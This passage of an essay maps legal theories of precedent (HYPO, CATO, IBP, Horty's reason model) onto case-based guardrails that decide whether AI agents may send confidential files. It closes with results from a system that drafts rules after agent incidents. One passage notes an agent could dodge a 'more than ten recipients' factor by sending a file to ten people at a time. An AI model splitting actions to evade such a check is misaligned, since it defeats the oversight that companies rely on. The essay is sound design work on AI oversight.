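| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

One dissenter among twelve readers gives a disagreement of about 0.41. The fourth rule therefore began at roughly the level of one dissenter in every conversation and ended at about one dissenter in every twelve or thirteen conversations.

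Part of the improvement probably comes from the rewritten rules requiring less. The first three rewrites turn a duty into a prohibition. A pancake recipe doesn't oppose slavery, so readers can disagree about whether it satisfies the original rule, but it plainly doesn't condone slavery. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. But He and colleagues give the torture rule as an example of a shift in meaning, though their discussion swaps the old and new wordings. They also acknowledge that more consistent judgments may not be the ones the rule's writers wanted.

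The same thing could happen to an oversight rule. A company might replace "protect confidential data" with "do not send files marked confidential". Reviewers would agree far more often, but the rule would no longer stop an unmarked customer list from going out.

### Written rules still need rulings

People who prefer to work from cases can reply that even if reviewers no longer make conflicting rules, judges can still read the same rule in conflicting ways. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. Told that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, the model shut a couple in the lift to protect them. When the researchers said that some time had passed, the model let them out under the same laws, because staying inside might now do more harm.

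The remedies support this reply too. The rewriting procedure starts from particular conversations that divided the readers, much as a court starts from a dispute. He and colleagues also include stare decisis among the legal safeguards they say AI training lacks. If a company writes "confidential" into a rule and keeps no record of how reviewers have applied the word, each reviewer has to interpret it afresh. A company that starts from written rules therefore still needs a case base, at least for questions about what the rules mean.

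A defender of the strict model can reply that the 2023 principles were poor rules. "Send no file to an address outside the company's domain" leaves much less to interpret than "minimise overall threats to humanity", and some guardrails go further by writing rules as executable code. But a more precise rule gets more cases obviously wrong. The domain rule blocks press releases and lets a contractor with a company address receive anything. The company has to decide how much of each kind of error to accept, and its decision may differ for a press release and a customer database.

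### What each side concedes

Sherwin accepts that strict precedent entrenches bad rules and can stop courts from adapting good ones to new conditions. She therefore wants judges to decide new questions on narrow grounds and to treat a new rule as provisional until it has held up in a significant number of cases. Once it has, they should hesitate to change it for one sympathetic party. Similarly, a guardrail rule drafted after a single incident would stay open to revision. Once it had held up across fifty varied requests, it would not be relaxed for a supplier in a hurry.

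She also thinks judges should keep reading old cases. Reading about the facts of earlier disputes reminds them of situations other than the one in front of them, which helps correct the distortion that another legal scholar, Frederick Schauer, sees in making rules from single cases. Sherwin thinks this benefit would remain even if reasoning by analogy had no other justification. A company that followed her advice would keep its incident log and check every proposed rule against it.

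On the case-by-case side, Sunstein and Caputo both accept that cases need some general principles to guide them. Neither has a good answer to Bentham's objection when the first incident would be a catastrophe. Anthropic's 2026 constitution leaves no room for judgment about mass-casualty weapons, though it relies on judgment almost everywhere else.

The two sides still disagree about what to do when a rule clearly covers a request but seems to fit it badly. On the strict view, the guardrail must refuse the request or send it to a human, who may let it through only by changing the rule for everyone. This keeps a long series of small exceptions from weakening the rule, but it also delays reasonable exceptions, and users who have to wait may start looking for ways around the guardrail.

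## The view that past cases supply arguments and do not settle the answer

When a guardrail passes a request to a human, that person may find past incidents that support opposite decisions. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, wrote HYPO, a program for lawyers with the same problem. It finds the past cases most like a new dispute, builds the best argument it can for each side, and leaves the decision to the user. Ashley and Rissland defended this design in *Compare and Contrast* (1987), arguing that in reasoning from cases "there seldom is one right answer".

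Contradictory rulings do less damage on this view than on the others. If reviewers have decided two similar incidents in opposite ways, each side can cite a case, and whoever decides the next request can see that the question is open.

### How HYPO argues

HYPO deals with American trade-secret law. A company can sue a rival that got hold of its confidential information by bribery, deception or a breach of trust, but only if the company made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. The program stored 33 cases and compared them along 13 dimensions, which are aspects of a dispute that can make one side's position stronger or weaker. One dimension is the number of outsiders the company told about its secret, and the company's claim gets weaker as that number rises. (The Case Repositories team used "dimension" more loosely.)

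HYPO ranks old cases by the dimensions they share with the new dispute. One case ranks above another only if it shares all the dimensions the other shares and at least one more. *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon's survey of this research, gives an example from a dispute about rivets. One old case shared three dimensions with the dispute and another shared two, but the first didn't rank higher because its three didn't include both of the second's. The ranking doesn't weight dimensions, so it can't show whether three of them matter more than a different two.

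The program then runs a three-step exchange. One side cites the highest-ranked case decided in its favor. The opponent distinguishes that case or cites a counterexample, meaning a case with the opposite outcome that ranks no lower. The first side then replies, usually by distinguishing the opponent's case.

Ashley and Rissland show this with their program HYPO, which argues both sides of a real dispute. Crown Industries had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and accused a competitor, Kawneer, of stealing its secrets. For Kawneer, HYPO cites Midland-Ross, a case in which a company lost after telling outsiders its secrets. For Crown, it responds that the company in Midland-Ross had told 100 outsiders, while Crown had told only a handful. It adds that the company in another case, Data General, won even though it had told 6,000. HYPO's rebuttal for Kawneer is that those 6,000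 people, unlike the people Crown told, had agreed to keep the secret.

HYPO also changes the facts to see what would shift the argument. For example, if the outsiders had promised Crown secrecy, Data General would rank above Midland-Ross and Crown's position would be much stronger. The real court ruled against Crown and also relied on Midland-Ross, which is encouraging, but this is only one example.

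### Which differences matter

Alexander worried that a reviewer can always distinguish a past case, because any two cases differ somewhere. In the 1990s Vincent Aleven, a doctoral student working with Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh, built CATO, a program to teach law students which differences are worth arguing about.

CATO describes 148 trade-secret cases using 26 factors, 13 for each side. A factor is either present or absent, which makes cases easy to compare, but whoever codes a case has to settle questions that HYPO left open to argument, such as how many outsiders a company can tell before the disclosure counts against it. *Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021) cites a judge who thought that showing drawings of parts to a few outsiders didn't necessarily destroy their secrecy. A coder following that judge would leave out the disclosure factor, but this wouldn't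 count in the company's favor, because the absence of a factor is not normally a point for the other side.

Only some differences between cases can be used to distinguish a precedent. A lawyer can point to a factor that helped the winner in the earlier case and is missing from the current one, or to a new factor that hurts the side relying on the precedent. She can't distinguish the precedent by pointing to differences that make the current case stronger for that side.

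Aleven's main addition was a hierarchy that links factors to broader concerns and, at the top, to five legal issues. Bribing an employee and deceiving the owner are different facts, but both are improper ways to get information. If the rival in the old case used deception and the rival in the new one used bribery, the lawyer relying on the old case can play down the difference by arguing that both methods were improper. If nothing in the new case shows that the rival used improper methods, her opponent can emphasise the difference. According to Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, playing down a difference is more persuasive the closer together the two factors are in the hierarchy.

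*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into exact rules. Suppose a factor that helped the winner of the precedent is missing from the new case. A lawyer can play down the difference if another factor in the new case supports the same concern for the same side, and can emphasise it if none does. Weak support doesn't count when the opponent has a factor that bears strongly on that concern. Because one factor may support several concerns, a lawyer can sometimes emphasise a difference under one and play it down under another. A difference is significant if she can emphasise it under at least one concern and cannot play it down under any.

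### The exchange on a file request

Suppose an agent wants to send a payroll file to an outside accounting firm that has signed a confidentiality agreement. No manager has approved the transfer. The case base contains two earlier rulings.

| Request | Factors | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Customer list to a supplier | C (confidential), X (external) | Refused |
| Test results to a contractor inside the organisation | C (confidential), D (signed agreement), A (manager's approval) | Allowed |
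| Payroll file to outside accountants | C (confidential), X (external), D (signed agreement) | Not yet decided |

The hierarchy needs two issues. The first is whether the recipient will keep the data secret; D counts for this and X counts against it. The second is whether the organisation has agreed to release the data; A counts for this and C counts against it.

The argument for sending the file is that a contractor was also given confidential data under a signed agreement. The argument against is that the contractor worked inside the organisation and had a manager's approval, and that a supplier outside the organisation was refused a confidential customer list. Neither ruling ranks above the other, because both earlier requests involved confidential data, but only the contractor's shares the signed agreement with the new request and only the supplier's shares the outside recipient.

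The side that wants to send the file can answer that the customer list case was different because the supplier had signed nothing. It can also argue that it matters less that the accountants are outsiders, because their signed agreement bears on the same issue. It has no reply on the missing approval, which is a significant difference because no other factor in the request suggests that the organisation agreed to release the payroll file.

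*Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2023) defines when past cases force an answer. Neither ruling does so here, because the case for sending the file is weaker than the contractor's and stronger than the supplier's. But the reviewer now knows that the question is whether a signed agreement is enough without a manager's approval. The reviewer could also vary the facts, as HYPO does. If a manager approved the transfer, the main objection would disappear, so the reviewer could ask a manager to approve it.

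The result depends on the hierarchy, so whoever designs it decides part of the question before any request arrives. If D and A both came under a single issue called "safeguards", the signed agreement could substitute for the missing approval, and the argument for refusal would lose its best point.

### What a reviewer gains

The number of possible combinations of factors is a good reason to expect only arguments from past cases. CATO's 13 factors for each side can form more than 8,000 sets per side, and Bench-Capon calculates that comparing the two sides' sets gives over 67 million possible pairs. The results of many comparisons follow from others, but he still doubts that courts have ever decided enough cases to settle the rest. A company with a few hundred adjudicated incidents will often have no ruling that settles a new request, though it may well have one that supplies a useful argument.

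It is less clear that reviewers decide better after seeing the arguments. In most of Chen and Zhang's groups, reading past cases did not make people significantly more accurate when they were free to choose the verdict, which counts against a view that always leaves the outcome to the reader. However, their participants saw a batch of similar cases. HYPO instead presents the best case for each side with a reply to it, which might help more, particularly with reviewers who habitually approve whatever an agent asks.

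Two reviewers who read the same exchange can also reach opposite decisions, and the method does nothing to end their disagreement.

A more basic problem is that a guardrail can't decide whether to let the agent continue from a pair of arguments alone. It could pass every contested request to a person, but then an agent left working overnight would still be waiting in the morning. A company could instead have a language model judge the exchange, but Zhang and colleagues found that models often miss some of the significant differences. The company would still have to tell the model how much weight to give an old ruling.

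### Turning arguments into predictions

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley later adapted CATO's method to give an answer. Their program, Issue-Based Prediction or IBP, starts from the legal definition of trade secret misappropriation. To win, a company must show that its information was valuable, that it tried to keep the information secret, and that the rival either used improper means or broke a confidential relationship by using the information. IBP works out which side each issue favors, using past cases when the factors conflict, and combines the results. It ignores an issue if the only factors that raise it have little effect on who wins.

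Bench-Capon reports a test on 184 trade-secret cases (186 in his results table). Brüninghaus and Ashley compared IBP with predictive versions of HYPO and CATO and with general machine-learning methods.

| Program | Correct | Cases left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 92% | 1 |
| A program that learns rules from the cases | 88% | Not stated |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method | 87% | 0 |
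| CATO | 77% | 22 |
| HYPO | 68% | 50 |

The comparison is unfair to HYPO and CATO, as Bench-Capon says, because their designers never meant them to predict anything. HYPO's low score comes mostly from the cases it left unanswered. It was right in 127 of the 136 cases it answered, or 93%. A guardrail could work the same way, acting where the precedents clearly favour one side and sending everything else to a human. Humans would have had to decide more than a quarter of these court cases. The share would probably be lower for an agent's ordinary requests, since people rarely go to court over easy questions.

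IBP's 92% accuracy is also a best case for the method. The test included the 148 cases from CATO's own collection, so the factor list already suited most of them. People had also coded the factors from judges' opinions, which mention the facts that turned out to matter. A guardrail has to identify the factors before anyone has ruled. Brüninghaus and Ashley built a companion program, SMILE, to find the factors in short written summaries of the cases. When IBP used SMILE's factors, its accuracy was much closer to 70%, according to Bench-Capon.

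### Finding the factors automatically

Language models have made this step easier. In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (2023), Gray, Savelka and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest which sentences in court opinions described a factor, then had people confirm or reject each label. The researchers judged this method a useful starting point for coding large collections.

A year later, in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, the same group (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024) studied 174 American court opinions on whether police had good enough reason to detain a driver on suspicion of drug trafficking. Typical factors include unusual nervousness and an implausible account of the journey. The researchers tested the factor labels indirectly, by measuring how well a statistical model could predict each court's conclusion from them. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect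 and 0 is no better than chance.

| Who wrote the list of factors | Who labelled the cases | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | An expert | 0.66 |
| Experts | Llama 3 | 0.61 |
| Experts | GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Language models, with a person refining the list | Llama 3 | 0.56 |
| Language models alone | GPT-4o | 0.36 |

The test portion had only about 35 cases, so the small gaps in the table mean little. The drop when no person worked on the list is larger, and suggests that these models could apply a good list of factors fairly well but weren't yet good at writing one. One model did find a possible factor that the experts' list lacked. Newer models may do better at both.

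Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, returned to CATO's 26 factors. They had language models write and label thousands of short passages, most of them illustrating a single factor. A person who checked 220 of the passages without seeing the labels agreed with the models on 217. They also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small models, and these classifiers detected almost perfectly whether a passage contained a given factor. But a program that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the passages must have been easy to classify. In a real incident, the evidence may be spread over a hundred commands, and whether a factor applies may depend on what the user meant to approve.

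A model can also learn from past cases without using factors. Abrams and Choi trained a language model on police officers' written accounts of stopping pedestrians, using 41,332 stops that lawyers had already coded. The model identified illegal stops with 88% accuracy, and with 95% accuracy on the three-quarters of cases where it was most confident. A guardrail trained this way would give an answer every time and could send the quarter of cases where it was least confident to a human. But few companies will have tens of thousands of incidents that lawyers have ruled on, while HYPO could generate arguments from 33 cases.

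## The view that a decision ranks the reasons in a case

Past cases provide reasons for and against sending the payroll file to outside accountants, but somebody still has to decide the request. On the fourth view, the person who decides ranks one reason above the reasons against it, and later reviewers have to respect that ranking.

The legal philosopher Grant Lamond proposed this account of precedent in 2005. Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, made it an exact model, now called the reason model. It can give a definite answer from one or two recorded cases, and it identifies the requests those cases leave undecided.

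Lamond thought of a precedent as a reason together with a list of facts that had failed to defeat it. Suppose that confidentiality outweighed a signed agreement in one case and the recipient's long record with the company in another. Lamond's list would include both facts. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* argues that this list is too crude, because a later court might still find that the two facts together outweigh confidentiality. Horty therefore revised this part of Lamond's proposal to compare sets of factors. In his model, the two decisions leave the question open, because neither weighed the agreement and the long record together.

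### How one ruling ranks reasons

Each recorded case needs a reason as well as its factors and outcome. In the model, a reason is a set of one or more factors that favour the same outcome. For example, "the data are confidential" is a reason to refuse, and so is "the data are confidential and the recipient is external". The recorded reason may leave out some of the factors that favoured the winning outcome.

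Suppose the reviewer refuses the payroll request because the file is confidential.

**Ruling 1.** Factors: C (confidential), X (external), D (signed agreement). Outcome: refuse. Reason: C.

The reviewer has ranked C above D. The larger set {C, X} also ranks above D, since adding a reason for refusal can't weaken the case for it. But X alone doesn't rank above D, because the reviewer didn't rely on it.

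Mullins (2026) gives the general definition in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. In a case with factors *F* decided for reason *R*, a reason *V* for the winning side outranks a reason *U* for the losing side exactly when *V* contains everything in *R* and *U* contains only factors in *F*.

A later decision is allowed only if adding it to the record doesn't result in the same two reasons being ranked in opposite orders. The guardrail must permit a request if every possible reason for refusing it would create such a conflict, and must refuse a request if every possible reason for permitting it would create one.

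Under this definition, two rulings with opposite outcomes contradict each other exactly when the reason for each ruling was also present in the other case. Each reviewer has then ranked their own reason above the other's.

### Two rulings and what follows from them

The agent tries again, this time with a manager's approval, so the factors are C, X, D and A. The reviewer can't permit the transfer on the ground that the accountants have signed an agreement, because ruling 1 ranked confidentiality above the agreement and confidentiality is present here too. But nobody had approved the first request, so ruling 1 didn't rank anything above A.

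**Ruling 2.** Factors: C, X, D, A. Outcome: permit. Reason: A.

This ranks A above C, above X, and above C and X together. One factor can outweigh several because the model doesn't count factors. Ruling 2 distinguishes ruling 1 without contradicting it, and C still outranks D. Three further requests show what the guardrail may now do.

An agent asks to send a confidential file to a colleague, and a manager has approved, so the factors are C and A. The only reason to refuse is C, but refusing for that reason would rank C above A, which contradicts ruling 2. The guardrail must therefore permit the request.

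Another agent wants to send a confidential file, without approval, to an outside firm that has signed an agreement. This is the combination {C, X, D} from ruling 1. D is the only reason for permitting it, so the guardrail must refuse. The manager's approval in ruling 2 makes no difference, because this request has no approval.

The third request involves C, A and a new factor, M (the data concern a child), which favours refusal. A reviewer could refuse because of M, ranking M above A, or permit because of A, ranking A above C and M together. Neither decision contradicts the earlier rulings, so the request is open, though the reviewer still can't refuse on the ground of confidentiality alone because of ruling 2.

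Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, proves that software can find these answers without building the whole ranking, as long as the case base is consistent. A stored ruling forces its outcome on a new request if the request contains the ruling's reason and no opposing factor that the earlier case lacked. A guardrail can check every stored ruling this way and, if none forces an outcome, send the request to a human, whose decision becomes a new ruling.

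The model also detects conflicts between reasons that a search for identical cases would miss. A second reviewer might permit a request with C, D and A because of the signed agreement. The software would reject that ruling because each reviewer's reason was also present in the other's case. The second reviewer could still permit the request by relying on the manager's approval instead.

The check has a gap because it compares rulings only in pairs. Suppose that at a different company, C outweighs D in one case, D outweighs X in the next, X outweighs A in a third, and A outweighs C in a fourth. If each case contains only the two factors named, no two rulings contradict each other. The model therefore accepts all four, although the preferences run in a circle and no single scale of importance could produce them.

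### What the recorded reason adds

The result model uses only the factors and the outcome of a case, not the reason for the decision. Alexander named the model, and Horty stated it exactly. Under it, a precedent binds only a fortiori, meaning only when the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The new case must contain every factor that helped the winner and no opposing factor that was absent from the precedent. Mullins traces the idea to the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart, who argued in 1930 that the ratio of a case links its material facts to its outcome and depends little on how the judge explained it.

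The two models treat rulings 1 and 2 quite differently.

| Factors in the new request | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|
| C, X, D | Refuse | Refuse |
| C, D | Refuse | Open |
| C, A | Permit | Open |
| C, X, A | Permit | Open |
| X, D | Open | Open |
| C, M, A | Open | Open |

The second row could describe a contractor inside the organisation who has signed an agreement and wants a confidential file. On the result model, ruling 1 doesn't settle this request, because the accountants were outsiders and the contractor isn't. On the reason model it does, because the reviewer in ruling 1 relied on confidentiality alone. If that reviewer had written "confidential and going to an outsider", ruling 1 wouldn't settle the contractor's request on either model.

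Horty shows that the result model is a special case of the reason model, in which the recorded reason includes every factor that favoured the winner. A company whose old incident log contains verdicts without explanations can therefore treat all the factors on the winning side as the reason, so that each old verdict constrains later decisions as little as the model allows.

Under the reason model, a ruling settles 2^(*w* − *r* + *k*) combinations of factors, where *w* is the number of factors on the company's list that favour the winning side, *r* is the number in the recorded reason, and *k* is the number of opposing factors present in the case. With the original four factors, ruling 1 settles four combinations and ruling 2 settles eight, and together they settle twelve of the sixteen. Under the result model, the same two rulings settle only six. Of the four combinations the reason model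 leaves open, only {X, D} has factors on both sides.

The share of possible cases that a ruling settles falls quickly as the list of factors grows. With ten factors on each side, a ruling that has one factor in its reason and one opposing factor settles 1,024 of more than a million combinations, or about 0.1%. Real requests are not spread evenly over the combinations, so the ruling could settle a much higher share of them.

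The formula also implies that a ruling settles more later cases when its reason is short and many factors favoured the losing side. The refusal to send the customer list, for example, had no opposing factors, so on either model it binds only requests that also have no factors in their favour. An incident log full of obvious mistakes would therefore make a weak case base, however long it was.

### Whether distinguishing can empty a ruling

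Alexander objected to distinguishing because a reviewer who may add exceptions can narrow a rule until it covers almost nothing. Many lawyers accept that courts narrow rules, and the legal philosophers Joseph Raz and A.W.B. Simpson described two conditions for doing so. The court may only add restrictions to the earlier rule, and the narrowed rule must still produce the original outcome in the case it came from and in any later case that relied on it.

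In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proves that narrowing rules under the two conditions allows exactly the same decisions as the reason model does. The conditions therefore serve to let later courts add to the earlier courts' ranking of reasons without reversing any of it. Without that purpose, it wouldn't be obvious why a later court that can see how to improve a rule should do so only under these conditions.

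Rulings 1 and 2 show why the two approaches agree. If we treat ruling 1 as the rule "refuse if the data are confidential", the reviewer can permit the request in ruling 2 by narrowing the rule to "refuse if the data are confidential, unless a manager has approved". The narrowed rule still requires refusing the original payroll request, which no manager had approved, so the change meets both conditions.

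Now suppose a reviewer wants to add "unless the recipient has signed an agreement". This also narrows the rule, but it fails the second condition: the accountants in ruling 1 had signed an agreement, so the new rule would no longer require refusing their request. In general, an exception fails when every factor it relies on was present in the earlier case, because the earlier decision already ranked other reasons above those factors.

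This partly answers Alexander. A reviewer can distinguish a ruling only if the new request involves a factor that favours the other side, was absent from the earlier request, and is on the company's list. Because the list is finite, so is the number of possible exceptions. For example, a supplier's need for a file by noon doesn't justify an exception unless the list includes urgency as a factor in favour of permission.

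But the model would still allow the series of exceptions that worried Alexander. The original refusal of the customer list had no opposing factors, so one reviewer could later make an exception for a signed agreement and another for a manager's approval. Ruling 1 is harder to make exceptions to because the agreement was present in that case and was outweighed. Reviewers can also introduce exceptions through the way they code requests. If they start to record D for suppliers who haven't signed, the guardrail will permit more and more even though the ranking stays the same.

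The reason model clearly separates distinguishing a ruling, which adds to the ranking of reasons, from overruling it, which contradicts part of that ranking. Software can detect the difference, so a company could let any reviewer distinguish a ruling but allow only a senior panel to overrule one.

Mullins describes another way courts can escape a precedent, which he calls restrictive reinterpretation. The later court declares that the earlier decision really depended on a fact the earlier judges had not mentioned in their reason. A reviewer who wants to give the contractor a confidential file might say that ruling 1 was really about confidential data going to outsiders. The reason for ruling 1 would then change from C to C and X together, and the reviewer could decide the contractor's request either way.

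If reviewers may do this freely, they can keep adding facts to the reason until it includes everything that favoured the winner. Mullins shows that the reason model then becomes the result model, and the original reviewer's reason has no force of its own. He argues that reinterpreting a precedent should count as a constrained form of overruling, and he looks for further limits on when courts may do it. A guardrail could quite easily apply his first suggestion by locking the reason field once a ruling is final and treating any later edit as an overruling.

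### Factors that come in degrees

Many features of a request come in degrees, such as how sensitive a file is or how many people will receive it, and simple factors can't represent those degrees. When Horty extended both models to such features, they gave identical answers, so the recorded reason no longer made any difference.

For example, suppose a reviewer refuses to send a file to 50 people because its sensitivity is at least 4 on a scale of 5. The next request is to send an equally sensitive file to 40 people. The reason for the first refusal applies in full, but a second reviewer can still permit the transfer because no more than 40 people will receive the file. That is a reason for permission, even if a weak one, and it was not true of the first request, so the first reviewer never ranked sensitivity above it.

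The same move works whenever the new request is slightly better for the losing side on any scale. The earlier decision then binds only requests that are at least as strong for the winning side on every scale, as under the result model. The problem arises because a slightly lower number on a scale can both remove a reason to refuse and add a reason to permit. Simple factors avoid it because the absence of a reason to refuse isn't itself a reason to permit.

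Adam Rigoni, in *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent*, offers one repair, which requires someone to mark the point on each scale where values switch from favouring one side to favouring the other. If the number of recipients favours permission only below ten, 40 recipients is no reason to send the file, and the earlier refusal binds. Horty's own repair, in *Modifying the reason model*, changes how a decision ranks reasons so that the stated reason matters again.

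Prakken objects that in practice it is often hard to say which side a particular value favours. A security team would probably agree that fewer recipients is safer, but might argue about whether fifteen recipients counts in favour of sending the file. He proposes a model in which people only have to say which side is helped when a value goes up or down. He accepts that this model can express less than the others, but thinks it may be easier to apply.

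A company could replace scales with ordinary factors such as "more than ten recipients". The stated reason would then work as it did in rulings 1 and 2. But the guardrail would treat eleven recipients the same as eleven thousand, and an agent could avoid triggering the factor by sending the file to ten people at a time.

### Concepts between the facts and the outcome

Reviewers often reason in steps. They may conclude from several facts that a recipient is trustworthy, and then weigh that conclusion against the sensitivity of the data. A conclusion that people draw from basic facts and then use as a reason is called an intermediate factor. CATO's hierarchy of factors contained many of these. Canavotto and Horty argue in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* that leaving intermediate factors out of the record changes what a decision requires.

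One example is a family in which two parents, Jo and Jack, follow each other's decisions. Emma asks Jo for ice cream. Emma had folded her clothes but thrown her toys on the floor, and she had handed in her homework but been inattentive in class. Jo concludes that Emma behaved at home, because she folded her clothes, and misbehaved at school, because she was inattentive. Jo gives her the ice cream because she thinks behaving at home matters more.

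Then Max asks Jack. Max made his bed and interrupted his teacher, so he too behaved at home and misbehaved at school. If Jo's reasoning is on record, Jack has to say yes. But if the record is flattened, so that it links only the basic facts to the outcome, it shows only that folding clothes outweighed throwing toys and being inattentive. Max did none of these things, so Jack is free to refuse.

Flattening can also create obligations that nobody intended. Suppose a child folds her clothes, hands in her homework and doesn't pay attention in class. Her mother decides that the homework makes up for the inattention, so the child did not misbehave at school, and gives her ice cream for behaving at home. The flattened record ranks folding clothes above inattention. The next day the child folds her clothes but doesn't pay attention or hand in her homework, so she has misbehaved at school. Under the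 flattened record, her mother must still give her ice cream, even though her mother never weighed good behaviour at home against bad behaviour at school.

Bench-Capon replies that intermediate factors aren't part of the law. Statutes and leading cases set out the main issues, but CATO's designers invented the layers in between to describe how judges reason, and judges might not recognise them. He therefore thinks decisions about issues can bind later courts but decisions about intermediate factors can't. Canavotto and Horty concede he may be right about trade-secret law, but they are interested in reasoning about norms generally, where the people making decisions can choose their own concepts.

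A company writing oversight rules is in that position. If a reviewer permits a transfer because the recipient is "bound to secrecy", and records that a signed agreement made it so, the ruling can extend to a lawyer who has signed nothing but has a professional duty of confidentiality. If the reviewer had recorded only the basic factor, the signed agreement, the ruling wouldn't cover the lawyer. However, the company would have to define "bound to secrecy" and apply it consistently, and reviewers could disagree at each extra step.

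### Building norms for machines piece by piece

Ilaria Canavotto, Horty and the philosopher Eric Pacuit have proposed using the reason model to give machines norms. They want to build up a body of norms from individual decisions that different people make in response to particular circumstances. One possible application is a robot childminder. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, the report of a 2023 seminar by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, includes Canavotto's summary of this work.

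Jo and Jack could train such a robot without writing a code of conduct. The first time Emma asked to stay up late, the robot would ask whichever parent was at home and record the relevant facts, the answer and the reason. If Max asked later, the robot would answer by itself if an earlier decision settled the matter, and otherwise ask a parent again. The parents would never have to agree on a theory of bedtimes, the kind of agreement Sunstein thought people could rarely reach. But they would have to accept each other's past decisions, including ones they would have made differently.

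Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, places this approach between the two usual ways of giving an AI system norms. People can write the norms by hand in a logical language, or a machine can learn them from data, but each method lacks something, such as scalability or transparency. With the reason model, people supply only individual decisions, and anyone can trace an answer back to the ruling that produced it.

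The model can also test a guardrail that learned its behaviour in some other way. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) compares a case base with a classifier that can decide for one side, decide for the other, or leave the case undetermined. The paper proves that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier can reproduce its rulings and still decide for the same side whenever that side gains factors or the other side loses them.

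A company could check its guardrail against this condition without knowing how the guardrail works. If the guardrail refuses to send a confidential file to a colleague but sends the same file to an outsider, with everything else equal, it has broken the condition, because the recipient being an outsider is an added reason to refuse. Passing the test would show only that the guardrail's decisions fit some consistent set of rankings, not that they were right.

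A drawback of building norms from separate decisions is that, under the model's definition, the order in which requests arrive can determine the norms. In the open request with factors C, M and A, a manager has approved sending confidential data about a child. If the reviewer on duty permits it because of the approval, every later reviewer must do the same when those factors recur. If a more cautious reviewer is on duty and refuses because the data concerns a child, later reviewers must refuse. Both decisions are consistent with all the earlier ones, so the company's policy may depend on who was on duty when the request arrived.

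Horty regards the growing ranking as a reasonable way for a group to combine its members' values, since each person contributes by settling questions that earlier decisions left open. This is more convincing when the deciders have equal standing and each get a fair share of the open questions. If one reviewer at a company handles most of the early incidents, the rest of the team will mostly apply that person's priorities.

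### What people have to supply

All these results assume that someone has already listed the factors. According to *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, judges almost never use factors in the model's sense, so the researchers who analysed trade-secret cases also relied on legal treatises to work out what mattered. A company has no such treatise for coding agents, so it has to decide for itself whether "external" is one factor or several. Any distinction it leaves out can't affect later decisions. For instance, a list with one factor for "the employee has left the job" can't distinguish someone who resigned from someone who was dismissed.

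Someone also has to decide which outcome each factor favours. Encryption may favour sending a file, because fewer people can read it, or refusing, because the guardrail can't inspect the contents. Two factors together can also mean something that neither means alone. *A factor-based definition* treats such a combination as a separate factor, which keeps the logic intact but lengthens the list of factors.

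A company must similarly decide whether a missing fact counts as a factor. In rulings 1 and 2, a manager's approval favours permission, and its absence favours neither side. A stricter company might count a lack of approval as a factor favouring refusal. Prakken notes that Horty would have this choice made separately for each factor. The choice can change the outcome, because a reviewer may rely on an absence as a reason only if it counts as a factor.

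Finally, people must supply the reason, and the model assumes that each case has exactly one and that it is clear. But panel members may agree on the outcome for different reasons, as the two reviewers of the customer list did. The company could record as the reason the factors that both reviewers accept, or it could fall back on the result model, though the ruling would then settle fewer requests.

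A short reason binds more later cases, so leaving out a fact by mistake can lead to wrong decisions in those cases. The reviewer in ruling 2 wrote that a manager's approval was enough. If she also relied on the accountants' signed agreement but didn't mention it, the guardrail will now send confidential files to outsiders who have signed nothing, as long as a manager approves. If she had written "approved and signed", those requests would have gone to a human. Before a reviewer confirms a reason, the software could show her which new requests it would settle.

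*AArm wrestling comparing analogical approaches and rule models for legal reasoning* compares Horty's model of precedent with the philosopher Katharina Stevens's model, which is based on analogy, and concludes that the better choice depends on the theorist's goals and assumptions about law. A guardrail has to act on most requests without waiting for a person, which favours a model that gives definite answers. But those answers are only as good as the list of factors, which people will write mainly from the failures they have already seen.

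## Whether rules drawn from past failures prevent new ones

Rules written from past failures may prevent those failures but not new ones. The four views disagree about how likely that is. Those who want rules to grow out of cases expect a ruling on one incident to help with similar incidents. Those who put general rules first expect a rule drawn from a single incident to fit that incident too closely or apply too broadly. Those who treat past cases as arguments would let the next reviewer decide how far a ruling extends. On the reason model, how far a ruling extends depends on how much of the old case the recorded reason includes.

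Several research groups have built guardrails that learn from failures and counted the failures that followed. Nearly all of them used benchmarks (fixed collections of test tasks) rather than logs of agents doing real work. The results depend heavily on how much the test tasks differed from the tasks the rules were drawn from.

### Running the same tasks again

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR, their system for drafting a guardrail rule after each incident, on three agents. One wrote and ran code, one handled objects in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. The researchers randomly sampled tasks from collections designed to lead agents into trouble, and ran each sample in three rounds. The agents had no learned rules in the first round. In later rounds, they had the rules from earlier rounds, and AIR could add or revise rules if incidents continued.

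| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

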